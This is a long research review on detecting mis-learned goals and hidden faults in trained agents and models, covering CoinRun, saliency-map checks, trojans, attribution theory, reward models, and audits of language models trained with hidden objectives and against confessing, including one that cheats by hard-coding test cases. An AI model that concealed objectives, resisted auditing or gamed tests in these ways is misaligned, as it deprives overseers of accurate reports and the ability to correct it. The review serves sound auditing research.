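The network has two outputs: an *actor*, which is the policy, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The researchers compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. In a typical run through the permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the agent reached the wall and fell after it passed through. The actor therefore behaves as if the goal were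 to go right, while the critic assigns the highest value to being at the wall.

None of these edits shows whether the agent is trying to reach the right-hand end of the level or just has a habit of pressing "right." A level where the route to that end first leads left could show this, as long as the agent can see the whole route. An agent trying to reach the end should take the detour, while one with only the habit should get stuck.

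Another explanation to rule out is that the agent pursues coins but can't recognize them in unusual places. In ordinary levels the coin is always ahead of the agent, so the network never sees one behind it. Such an agent would still run right, because that is where coins have always been. The same problem arises with the delivery robot that values intact goods but can't read the label.

Researchers have better evidence about perception for a maze-solving agent. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines a network that steers a mouse through mazes, sometimes to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner. About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels track the position of the cheese. Replacing their activations with those from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere changed the mouse's behavior, but activations from a different maze with the cheese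 in the same place had little effect. So the network detects where the cheese is and can act on that information, which makes poor perception a less likely reason for the mouse's trips to the corner.

### What attribution showed before the coin moved

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues studied a CoinRun agent in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), before anyone had published the moved-coin test. Their work therefore gives some idea of whether attribution methods, such as saliency maps, would have revealed the wrong goal in advance.

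"Understanding RL Vision" applied integrated gradients to a hidden layer of the network instead of to the pixels. This divides the critic's estimate of the agent's chance of success among the layer's activations at each position in the image. The paper then combined the layer's channels into a few features and named each one after the image patches that activated it most. Separate features responded to coins, saws and enemies. Coins usually raised the estimate, and enemies usually lowered it. In one frame, the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape next to a wall for a coin.

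The researchers checked the features by editing the network's weights to remove one feature at a time. Without the saw feature, the agent died on saws in 12.76% of levels, up from 0.37%. When they made the saws invisible to the original network, it died on them in 32.20% of levels, so the edited network still had other ways of detecting saws. They did the same for enemies moving left but did not report a test of the coin feature.

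The published network also runs past a moved coin, although that test used a slightly different version of the game. Without that test, someone reading these results in 2020 could easily have concluded that the agent was pursuing coins.

The maps could mislead because they explain the critic's estimate, which the agent doesn't use when it chooses an action. They could also mislead because coins and long walls appear together at the end of every level. Hilton and colleagues gave this explanation for why some features had an effect in the unexpected direction. If the estimate should rise by 2 points when the end comes into view, the network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give nearly the same estimate in ordinary levels.

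Langosco and colleagues made gradient maps of their agent's critic after they knew about the problem. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin, but the researchers could conclude only that the wall seemed more important and that the coin might still matter somewhat. It was often hard to tell whether an object raised or lowered the critic's estimate, and saws sometimes appeared to raise it. Comparing images with and without the coin gave a much clearer answer.

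Inspection can reveal such problems in advance if the policy is simple enough to read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains small decision trees as policies. In one grid world, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved during training. The tree showed that the agent had not learned the general goal, and tests with the goal and lava moved confirmed this. But the agent got stuck in those tests, which under the definitions above looks more like a failure of capability than the pursuit of a wrong goal.

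### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

Moving the coin exposed the fault because somebody thought of moving it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* studies a way to automate that search during training. It uses *regret*, the reward a policy loses compared with the best possible policy for the same level. If V(π; θ) is the average total reward that policy π earns in level θ, the regret is

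G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Ordinary training maximizes the average reward over all levels. Suppose the total reward in a level is between 0 and 1, and the proxy goal conflicts with the intended one in a fraction α of the training levels. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α. If training stops once the policy's average reward is within ε of the best possible, it can stop at this policy when α ≤ ε.

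*Minimax regret* training adds an adversary that chooses the levels where the policy has the most regret, while the policy learns to minimize that regret. A mouse that ignores the cheese would then face mostly mazes with the cheese away from the corner. The paper proves that a policy within ε of the best result under this training has an average reward within ε of the maximum for any mixture of the available levels. The proof assumes a perfect adversary and a policy that can see the whole level.

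The experiments used three grid games and varied the share of conflicting levels from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary training, agents learned the intended goal in the cheese-in-the-corner and keys-and-chests games only when that share reached about 10%. In the third game, where the cheese usually lies on a dish, about 1% was enough. All the adversarial methods succeeded at 1% in the corner game. The most flexible adversary, which also edits levels, succeeded at every share above zero in all three games when it had access to the highest possible reward for each level.

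In the keys-and-chests game, training with that adversary did worse than ordinary training when the adversary had to estimate the highest possible reward from past attempts. The agent rarely gets a high score by chance in levels with few chests, so its past attempts gave little evidence of how much reward it was missing.

The adversary searches for levels where ignoring something greatly reduces the agent's reward. Those are also the levels where an ignored input is good evidence about the agent's goal. But the adversary can only choose among the changes available to it, so it will never find the problem if no training level has a moved coin and it can't move the coin itself. The designers also need a reward that is correct in the unusual levels the adversary finds.

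### A language model that goes for a useless key

What an agent fails to ignore can also reveal its goals. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, the model from the belief–action study described earlier, in text-based grids. They instructed it to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

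The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 of 100 runs. Overall, 97.2% of its moves were optimal, but 75% of the rest took it toward the key. In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one of them had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in 67.3% of runs.

Adding a useless key does not change the task, so a detour to fetch it shows excessive sensitivity. In the second grid, both paths are optimal, so taking the one with the key is not a mistake, but consistently choosing it can still reveal a preference.

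These figures need baselines. In an open grid, roughly half of all moves bring an agent closer to any given square, so 75% is less striking than it sounds. The researchers ran a matched version of the two-path grid without the key, but they don't report how often the model took the same path in that version. If the model already favored that path, the key explains less of the 67.3%. The model reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it, a difference too small to mean much with about 100 pairs of runs.

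Some wrong moves may also occur because the model represents the grid incorrectly. For grids without keys, Arghal and colleagues used probes to reconstruct the layout from the model's activations. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one.

The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games and doesn't fully suppress that association when the task makes it irrelevant. A simpler possible explanation is that the model treated the instructions as a hint that the key would be useful. Even in the grids without a door, the instructions described keys as able to unlock doors and explained at length that the agent must pick up a key before it can open one. Running the same grids with instructions that never mention doors, or that describe the K on the map as a stone, would help distinguish the two explanations.

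## Saliency maps checked against interventions

The saliency maps of the CoinRun agent were compatible with more than one goal, and moving the coin ruled one of them out. Researchers have drawn many conclusions from saliency maps of agents that play Atari video games, but have rarely tested those conclusions this way. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers that cite the main saliency methods for agents and found 46 claims, in 11 of the papers, that relied on a saliency map. In all 46, researchers assumed that the agent was focusing on the bright areas, and in 40 they also explained its behavior. Only three claims had further evidence, which for one of them consisted of more saliency maps.

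### Editing the game to test what the maps suggest

Atrey and colleagues first restated such claims in a form that an experiment could refute: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned to represent something, which leads to a certain behavior. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Strong agents dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. A half-dug tunnel can look bright on the saliency map, and a popular explanation is that the agent has learned to recognize tunnels and aim at them. If so, a tunnel elsewhere in the wall should also be bright.

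The researchers moved the tunnel using Toybox, a version of the Atari games that lets experimenters set the position of every object. Saliency methods usually change pixels instead, by blurring a patch or covering it in gray. This can produce a screen that the game would never display, and the network's reaction to it may be a poor guide to how it plays.

They trained agents on Breakout and on Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, and made three types of map. A *Jacobian* map is a gradient map for an agent's outputs. To make a *perturbation* map, they blurred one small patch at a time and recorded how much the outputs changed. For an *object* map, they hid one whole object at a time instead.

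| What the maps suggested | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Breakout agent aims at tunnels | Shift or mirror the bricks, with or without the ball and paddle | The tunnel's brightness depended on where it was |
| The Amidar agent uses the displayed score to find its way | Reset, randomize, freeze or count down the score | The agent's reward changed, but the score stayed about as bright |
| The Amidar agent watches for enemies that are close | Move enemies closer or farther away | Brightness did not depend on distance |

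The Breakout result shows that a tunnel that is bright on the saliency map is poor evidence that the agent generally aims at tunnels. The result doesn't rule this out, because the researchers measured the map and not where the ball went. The agent may also have learned to aim at tunnels only in certain places.

In Amidar, the displayed score has no effect on the game, so changing it is a task-preserving edit. Yet all four edits changed how much reward the agent collected over 1,000 steps, typically because it died early. The map had highlighted something the agent depended on and should have ignored. Without the map, few people would have thought to edit the score. But the map was a poor guide to how much an edit would matter. The correlation between the change in the score's brightness on the map and the change in reward ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, and only one correlation was statistically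 significant. Some of the edited scores were unlike any the agent had seen in training, which may explain part of the effect.

The claim about nearby enemies came from watching the maps during play. Over 1,000 frames, one of the five enemies tended to be brighter on the maps when it was closer, with a correlation of −0.275 between distance and brightness. When the researchers moved that enemy themselves, the correlation was only −0.028. Something else that varied with distance during normal play probably produced the pattern.

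Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for forming hypotheses about an agent but not for confirming them. Maps have remained more common than counterfactual methods. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists 32 entries under saliency maps and five under counterfactual states, which are altered situations in which the agent would act differently. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites a study in which Atari agents' maps came to resemble human gaze patterns as the agents improved, though agents with humanlike maps could still have different goals from humans.

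### An agent that copied hints

The best evidence in favor of saliency maps for agents comes from Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, who introduced the perturbation map. For each location on the screen, they blur the surrounding patch and calculate

S = ½‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

where π(I) is the list of the agent's action scores for the original frame and π(I′) is the list for the blurred one. A location is bright if blurring it changes the scores a lot. They make a separate map for the critic.

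To test whether saliency maps could expose a shortcut, researchers added "hint pixels" to the top of the screen in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders that encoded the move an expert agent would make. One group of agents learned to predict the expert's moves with these hints, while a control group learned with random values in the same pixels. Both groups reached or exceeded human baselines. The researchers couldn't tell the groups apart by watching them play, but their saliency maps differed clearly in all three games.

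The researchers then showed 31 students videos of one agent from each group playing Breakout, first without the maps and then with them. They asked which agent had the more robust strategy:

| | Control agent (correct) | Agent with hints | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 35.5% | 48.4% | 16.1% |
| Video with map | 58.1% | 25.8% | 16.1% |

With the maps, 67.7% also recognized that the agent with hints mainly used the hint pixels. So the maps helped people notice a fault they had no particular reason to suspect. But the gain in the table is only seven students, and some of it may come from seeing the videos a second time. The fault was also easy for a map to reveal, because the agent relied on a small patch that was always in the same place.

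Greydanus and colleagues also used maps to conclude that their Pong agent was ignoring the ball. As the ball approached, the map was bright around the agent's paddle and dim around the ball, so they inferred that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that always beat this predictable opponent. But they blurred only the current frame, and the agent's memory could have held the ball's position and speed from earlier frames. An agent that tracked the ball well might therefore produce the same map. Changing the ball's course in midair would distinguish the two explanations, because an agent repeating memorized moves should miss.

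The agents played Ms. Pac-Man badly, and the maps suggested that the agents weren't tracking the ghosts. The researchers therefore checked the rewards and found that an agent received zero reward, rather than a penalty, when a ghost caught it. That may explain the problem, although a caught agent also loses the chance to collect more points.

### Maps that stay the same when the network is destroyed

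A saliency method can itself be excessively invariant. If a map is meant to show what a network has learned, it should change when random numbers replace the network's learned weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the weights one layer at a time, starting from the output, in a standard ImageNet classifier and several smaller networks. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels so that a network could only memorize them. The network then classified over 95% of the training images correctly but did no better than chance on new ones.

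Gradient maps and Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients at a late layer of the network, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing the gradient, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of its scores became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as randomization began, but a person could still make out the photographed bird in the map after the researchers had randomized several blocks of layers. The method multiplies the gradients by the difference between the image and the baseline, so the image remains visible in the map regardless of what the network has learned.

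Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to that output. An edge detector would outline the bird in a picture of a bird, so a saliency map that does the same can look convincing without showing anything about the network.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the results of these tests depend on the task. Guided backpropagation passes them when each picture contains more than one object and only one of the objects determines the label. Researchers still use the randomization test, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). Passing it shows that a map depends on the network, but not that someone could use the map to find a fault.

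### Shortcuts that the investigator doesn't know about

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly et al., 2022) tested that directly by planting shortcuts in image classifiers. The classifiers estimated age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays, or identified dog breeds. The researchers added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images for one class.

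The researchers tested whether a model relied on the shortcut by adding the tag to images that the model had assigned to other classes and counting how often it switched to the class associated with the tag. A model counted as faulty if it switched more than 85% of the time and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time. They used these results as the ground truth for judging the saliency maps.

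The researchers compared each map of a tagged image with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. On their scale, a similarity of 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high:

| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, model relies on tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands, model ignores tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
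| Dogs, model relies on tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, model ignores tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

SmoothGrad averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image. All four methods highlighted the tag whether or not the model relied on it. On the dog photographs, the gradient map matched the ideal slightly better for the model that ignored the tag. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it. None of the methods was reliable for the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

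An investigator who doesn't know about the tag may have no tagged images to examine. To simulate this, the researchers compared maps from faulty and normal models on clean images. For the hand X-rays, the two models' maps were only weakly similar for three methods (0.35 to 0.39) but more similar for guided backpropagation (0.75). In practice, though, an investigator usually has no normal model to compare with, and a map of an image without a tag can't highlight the tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), by contrast, proposes a different way to score explanation methods and argues that some may be able to detect unknown shortcuts.

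Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. These are the median ratings for the faulty model:

| Explanation shown | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
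| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

The maps made people somewhat more doubtful of the model but didn't lead them to reject it. Only warned participants who had TCAV rejected it. TCAV measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user names, such as a tag, so the user needs a hypothesis to test. None of the groups could add or remove a tag and see whether the model's answer changed.

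### Searching for the trigger of a trojan

A *trojan* is a planted fault that makes a network give a particular output when its input contains a trigger. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) implanted 12 trojans in an ImageNet classifier. For four of them, the trigger was a small picture inserted into the image, such as a smiley emoji that made the network classify the image as a bullfrog 95.8% of the time. For another four, it was the style of the whole image, such as a wood-grain texture. For the last four, it was an everyday object already in the photograph, such as a fork, which made the network classify the image as a cicada 30.8% of the time.

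The researchers tested 16 attribution methods on the inserted pictures. They gave each method 100 images that contained a trigger and measured how well its map matched the trigger's location. They repeated this on a second network and used an edge detector as the baseline. Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods modestly beat the edge detector on average, including plain gradients and LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's behavior near one input.

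They also tested nine *feature synthesis* methods, which don't need any images with the trigger. These methods search for a picture or patch that pushes the network toward a chosen output, such as "cicada". For each method, the researchers showed the results to 100 people and asked them to pick the real trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The best methods did much better, but none helped people find the trigger more than half the time overall, and none worked in general for the style trojans.

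The results from the two halves of the study aren't directly comparable. The attribution methods started with images that already contained the trigger, but the researchers scored their maps by pixel overlap. The synthesis methods started with less information, but people only had to recognize the trigger in a list. Casper and colleagues also warn that implanted trojans tend to be unusually strong, so ordinary faults may be harder to find.

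Feature synthesis automates the search for an informative edit. One of the new methods, SNAFUE, looks for natural images to paste into a picture. It found that a pasted cat could make a classifier label a photocopier as a printer, a fault nobody had planted. However, these methods search for changes that alter the output, so they find excessive sensitivity. Finding excessive invariance would require searching for changes that matter to a person but don't change the output, like those in the digit pictures that Tramèr and colleagues generated.

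Attribution works better when the trigger is a single word and the investigator already has inputs that contain it. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026), a method that combines attribution with information from the model's internal layers ranked the trigger word first in 499 of 500 cases.

### Why an attribution score may be no better than a guess

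*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* gives a mathematical reason for some of these failures. The theorem covers methods that are *complete* and *linear*, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its feature scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds together a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

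With only one feature, completeness fixes the score entirely. It has to equal the output for the real input minus the output for the baseline, whatever the model does in between. Take the brightness w of the watermark from the toy cat detector, with a real value of 2 and a baseline of 0, and consider four invented models:

| Model | Output at w = 0 | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 2.2 | Attribution at w = 2 |
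|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 3·min(w, 1) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B: 1.5w | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 3.3 | 3 |
| C: 4w up to w = 1, then 5 − w | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2.8 | 3 |
| D: w up to w = 1, then 2 − w | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |

Making the watermark slightly brighter doesn't change A's output, raises B's and lowers C's, but all three have the same positive attribution. D's output changes, but its attribution is zero. So a positive score doesn't mean more of the feature would raise the output, and a zero doesn't mean the model ignores the feature.

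The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the range of changes the investigator cares about, and that the type of model is flexible enough to bend between that range and the baseline, as A, C and D do at w = 1. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough. Under these assumptions, for any behavior near the input and any attribution score, some model has both.

Suppose an investigator uses only the attribution score to decide whether a model responds to a feature in some particular way. Let H be the investigator's lowest chance of correctly answering "yes" for any model that does, and F the highest chance of wrongly answering "yes" for any model that doesn't respond at all. The theorem proves that

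H ≤ F

and an investigator who ignored the score and flipped a coin would achieve H = F.

This is a worst-case result, and training might never produce the worst-case models, so the paper also tests networks trained on eight real datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, such as credit applications, but on images every method was close to guessing. However, the image tests used single pixels. People usually look at whole regions of a saliency map, so they may learn more from it than these results suggest.

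The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, which correctly predicts the effect of a small enough change. At w = 2, the gradient is 0, 1.5, −1 and −1 for the four models. It can still mispredict the effect of larger changes, as gradient saturation in A shows.

Running the model again on changed inputs avoids the problem, because the investigator observes the behavior instead of inferring it from a summary. In the table, one extra run at w = 2.2 distinguishes A, B and C. The paper also calculates how many runs are enough. Suppose the output can't change faster than L per unit of the feature. A response of size ε somewhere in a range of width δ can't then be a very narrow spike, and n runs at random points in the range will detect it with probability

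1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs give a 92% chance of detecting a response. There are no false alarms, because the output never changes if the model doesn't respond. The impossibility result for attribution methods still holds when we limit how fast the output can change.

The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten pixels, a chance of over 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. An investigator who already has a meaningful change in mind, such as moving a coin, avoids most of these runs by not searching every combination of pixels.

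*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related result, checked by computer, about rankings of correlated features. If two features carry much the same information, equally good models can rely on either one, so accurate rankings will differ between models. No method can therefore always rank every feature, describe each model faithfully and stay stable across models.

### Language models with hidden objectives

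Researchers have also tested whether auditors can discover an objective trained into a language model. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) reports that Marks and colleagues, earlier that year, trained a misaligned model using an exploitable reward model and then compared auditing techniques by how well each helped diagnose the problem. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the hidden objective.

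Human teams can't repeat such a test once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. One behavior was to favor Russia's interests subtly in policy discussions, and another was to withhold information from users who might harm animals. They also trained the models not to confess. The investigator could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each model and set of tools:

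| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion has the model continue raw text outside a conversation. User sampling has it write the user's next message, and prefilling supplies the first words of its answer. In the three best conditions, a second language model wrote varied prompts for these techniques. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

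Five of the tools used the model's internal activations. Sparse autoencoders break the activations into features that people can interpret, the logit lens translates them into predicted words, and activation oracles describe them in ordinary language. The other two were forms of steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations. On the easiest models, these five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the strongest training against confessing, they lowered it slightly. None of the tools scored the words of a prompt by their influence on the answer, so AuditBench provides no evidence about how well saliency maps would have done.

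It does show how an investigator can find a clue and then test it with an edit. In one hidden behavior, the model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely found this with chat alone, and no tool that used internal activations helped. With user sampling and generated prompts, it found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. The model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which prompted the investigator to compare how it treated users from different AI companies. The user's employer shouldn't affect the feedback, so this comparison showed that the model was too sensitive to it. A saliency map might have highlighted the employer's name, but only if the investigator had already thought to include it in a prompt.

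The investigator didn't always make good use of clues. Some of the models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder revealed features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and missed the behavior. People reading saliency maps can have the same difficulty. For models that had learned their behavior from example conversations and were trained most strongly against confessing, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

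Sparse autoencoders worked better in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), which planted three objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand, in each of two models. The feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six paired runs. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the rate at which the models expressed the objective fell from 100% to zero, which confirmed that the feature mattered. But the method worked from transcripts in which the objective was already visible, an advantage that an auditor who knows nothing about the objective would lack.

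### What maps are still useful for

Saliency maps are still an easy way to look for something to edit, as in Amidar, where they highlighted the score. They can also help after a failure, when an investigator has an input that produces the wrong answer and wants to know which part to change. Occlusion may have done best in Casper and colleagues' test because it is itself a crude edit.

None of these studies directly compares saliency maps with input edits as ways to find a wrong goal. To do so, researchers could hide faults in agents or language models, give some investigators maps and let others edit inputs, and count the faults and false alarms that each group reported in the same amount of time. A third group with both tools would show whether maps help people choose better edits.

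The faults would also need to include cases where a system wrongly ignores an input. Hint pixels, hospital tags and trojan triggers are inputs that a system wrongly responds to, so a saliency map can highlight them. An agent that ignores penalties or a moved coin may leave nothing on the map, so the existing tests probably make maps look better at finding faults than they are.

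## Reward models that score answers without the question

A good answer to one question is usually a bad answer to another, so changing the question should normally change the score a reward model gives an answer. Researchers have tested this by removing, swapping and altering questions. Interpreting their results requires knowing what a reward model's training leaves undetermined.

### The Bradley–Terry loss and its free offset

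In the usual method, people compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Let r(x, y) be the score for answer y to question x, let y⁺ be the answer people preferred, and let y⁻ be the other one. The *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula from 1952, turns the gap between the two scores into a probability that people prefer y⁺:

P = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m))

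Training lowers the loss −ln P, which pushes the preferred answer's score up relative to the other one's.

Now add to every score an amount c(x) that depends on the question but not on the answer. It cancels:

[r(x, y⁺) + c(x)] − [r(x, y⁻) + c(x)] = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)

The loss is the same for any value of the offset c, so training on comparisons can't determine c. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) makes this argument and lists which uses of a reward model the offset affects.

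An invented example shows the difference between a harmless offset and a harmful one. The questions ask for the capitals of France and Italy, and the two possible answers are "Paris" and "Rome":

| Scoring rule | France: "Paris" | France: "Rome" | Italy: "Paris" | Italy: "Rome" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the question | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.05 |
| Same, plus 5 for Italy | 3 | 0 | 5 | 8 | 0.05 |
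| Ignores the question | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.13 |

The first two rules rank the answers to each question identically, so the offset makes no difference in *best-of-N selection*, where a reward model picks the best of N answers to one question. It also makes no difference in GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers to one question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. The offset does matter when developers compare answers to different questions, for instance to filter training data. If they keep the two highest-scoring answers of the four, they get both correct answers under the first rule, but under the second they get both answers about Italy, one of which is wrong.

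The third rule prefers "Paris" whatever the question is. Its high loss reveals the flaw here because the two questions call for opposite rankings. If the better answer in every training pair were also better written, a rule that judged only the writing could take the shortcut of ignoring the question and still reach a low loss. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao et al., 2025) separates a prompt-free reward, which depends only on the answer, from a prompt-related reward, which depends on the question and answer together. The third rule has only a prompt-free reward.

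The second rule also shows how a raw score can mislead in a swap test. Moving "Paris" from the question about France to the one about Italy raises its score from 3 to 5, although the answer is now wrong.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how much the offset matters for filtering. They took 378 prompts with four human-rated answers each and used each of six reward models to select the 30% of all answers it scored highest. On a helpfulness scale from 0 to 4, the selected sets averaged 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. The researchers then subtracted from each score the same model's average score for the other answers to that prompt. This did not change the ranking within any prompt, but it lowered the average helpfulness of the selected sets by 0.07 to 0.33 points. For the three models trained only on comparisons, the drop was 0.15 to 0.33 points, so their scores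 had contained useful information about which prompts had good answers, even though the training loss did not require it.

A fixed cutoff is less reliable. For five of the six models, a cutoff that kept 30% of the answers to one half of the prompts kept 46% to 60% of the answers in a related dataset.

### Removing, swapping and altering the question

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested four reward models for mathematics. These models learn from solutions marked correct or incorrect and output an estimated probability that a solution is correct. Their scores therefore have no arbitrary offset, and a changed score means a changed estimate. Three of the models were *process reward models*, which score each step of a solution, and the researchers used the last step's score. The fourth was an *outcome reward model*, which scores the solution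 as a whole.

The researchers sampled 32 solutions per problem and recorded how much each score changed after an edit. Removing the question changed the scores least. Pairing a solution with another problem's question changed them more, and replacing the numbers in the question with random ones changed them most, especially on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Cutting the second half of a solution tended to have a larger effect than cutting the first half. Leaving only the final answer had the largest effect of all the cuts. The paper plots the distributions of these changes but doesn't give averages.

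Xu and colleagues also checked whether the edits changed the ranking of solutions to the same problem. The correlation with the original ranking stayed highest when they removed the question, and it rose with the number of solutions. It was noticeably lower when they substituted another question and much lower when they removed the first half of the steps.

Finally, they used the edited inputs for best-of-N selection. A Qwen model wrote 16 solutions per problem and a much weaker Llama model wrote 8. These are the average accuracies on four benchmarks:

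| Input to the reward model | Qwen, 1.5B process model | Qwen, 7B process model | Llama, outcome model | Llama, process model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward model | 64.4 | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Question and solution | 66.5 | 67.4 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Question removed | 66.1 | 67.2 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| First half of steps removed | 65.5 | 66.4 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Second half of steps removed | 64.6 | 65.5 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
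| Another question substituted | 65.4 | 64.5 | 24.0 | 23.2 |

(The last two figures for the 7B model are the means of the four benchmark scores. The averages printed in the paper, 64.5 and 64.7, don't match those scores.)

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent, and that understanding the question matters less than people assume. The Llama results are a more informative test of this than the first comparison in the table. With Llama, the outcome model added 10.4 points, and removing the question eliminated 3 of them, nearly a third of the benefit. In the first comparison, removing the question lowered the 1.5B model's score by only 0.4 points, but the reward model had added only 2.1 points, so there was little benefit to lose.

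Substituting another question had a much larger effect. It eliminated nearly all of the 7B model's benefit, and with Llama it made selection slightly worse than using no reward model. If these reward models had ignored the question, the substitution would have changed nothing. The paper doesn't specify whether all the solutions to a problem received the same wrong question, which could weaken this evidence. If they received different ones, some questions may have raised or lowered the score of any solution paired with them, which would scramble the ranking even if the model never compared the question with the solution.

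### Why removing the question may remove very little

A written solution often repeats what the question said. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example question in which Jeff's work is 3 miles away and he walks there and back 5 times a week. The solution begins by saying that Jeff walks 3 miles to work and 3 miles back. A reader who sees only the solution can still recover the distance and check the arithmetic. The question and the solution partly duplicate each other, like the delivery robot's red boxes and "fragile" labels.

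Many wrong solutions also contain an error that a reader can spot without the question, such as a slip in multiplication. A good grader could catch these errors and choose well among several solutions without seeing the problem. Xu and colleagues did not measure how often their solutions restate the question or how many of the errors are visible without it.

The closest evidence comes from Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, who replaced every prompt with one generic instruction and scored the original answers again. Grouping the answers by their original prompt still explained between 44% and 59% of the variation in scores for the six main reward models, compared with 34% to 64% when the models saw the real prompts. The answers alone evidently contain much of what makes scores differ from one prompt to another, but not everything the models need to match human ratings. On a second dataset, the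 correlation between a prompt's average score and its average human rating was 0.40 to 0.58 with the real prompts and −0.03 to 0.15 with the generic one.

A direct test would be to rewrite the solutions so they no longer restate the question, then remove the question. If restatement explains why removing the question had little effect before, accuracy should now fall much more.

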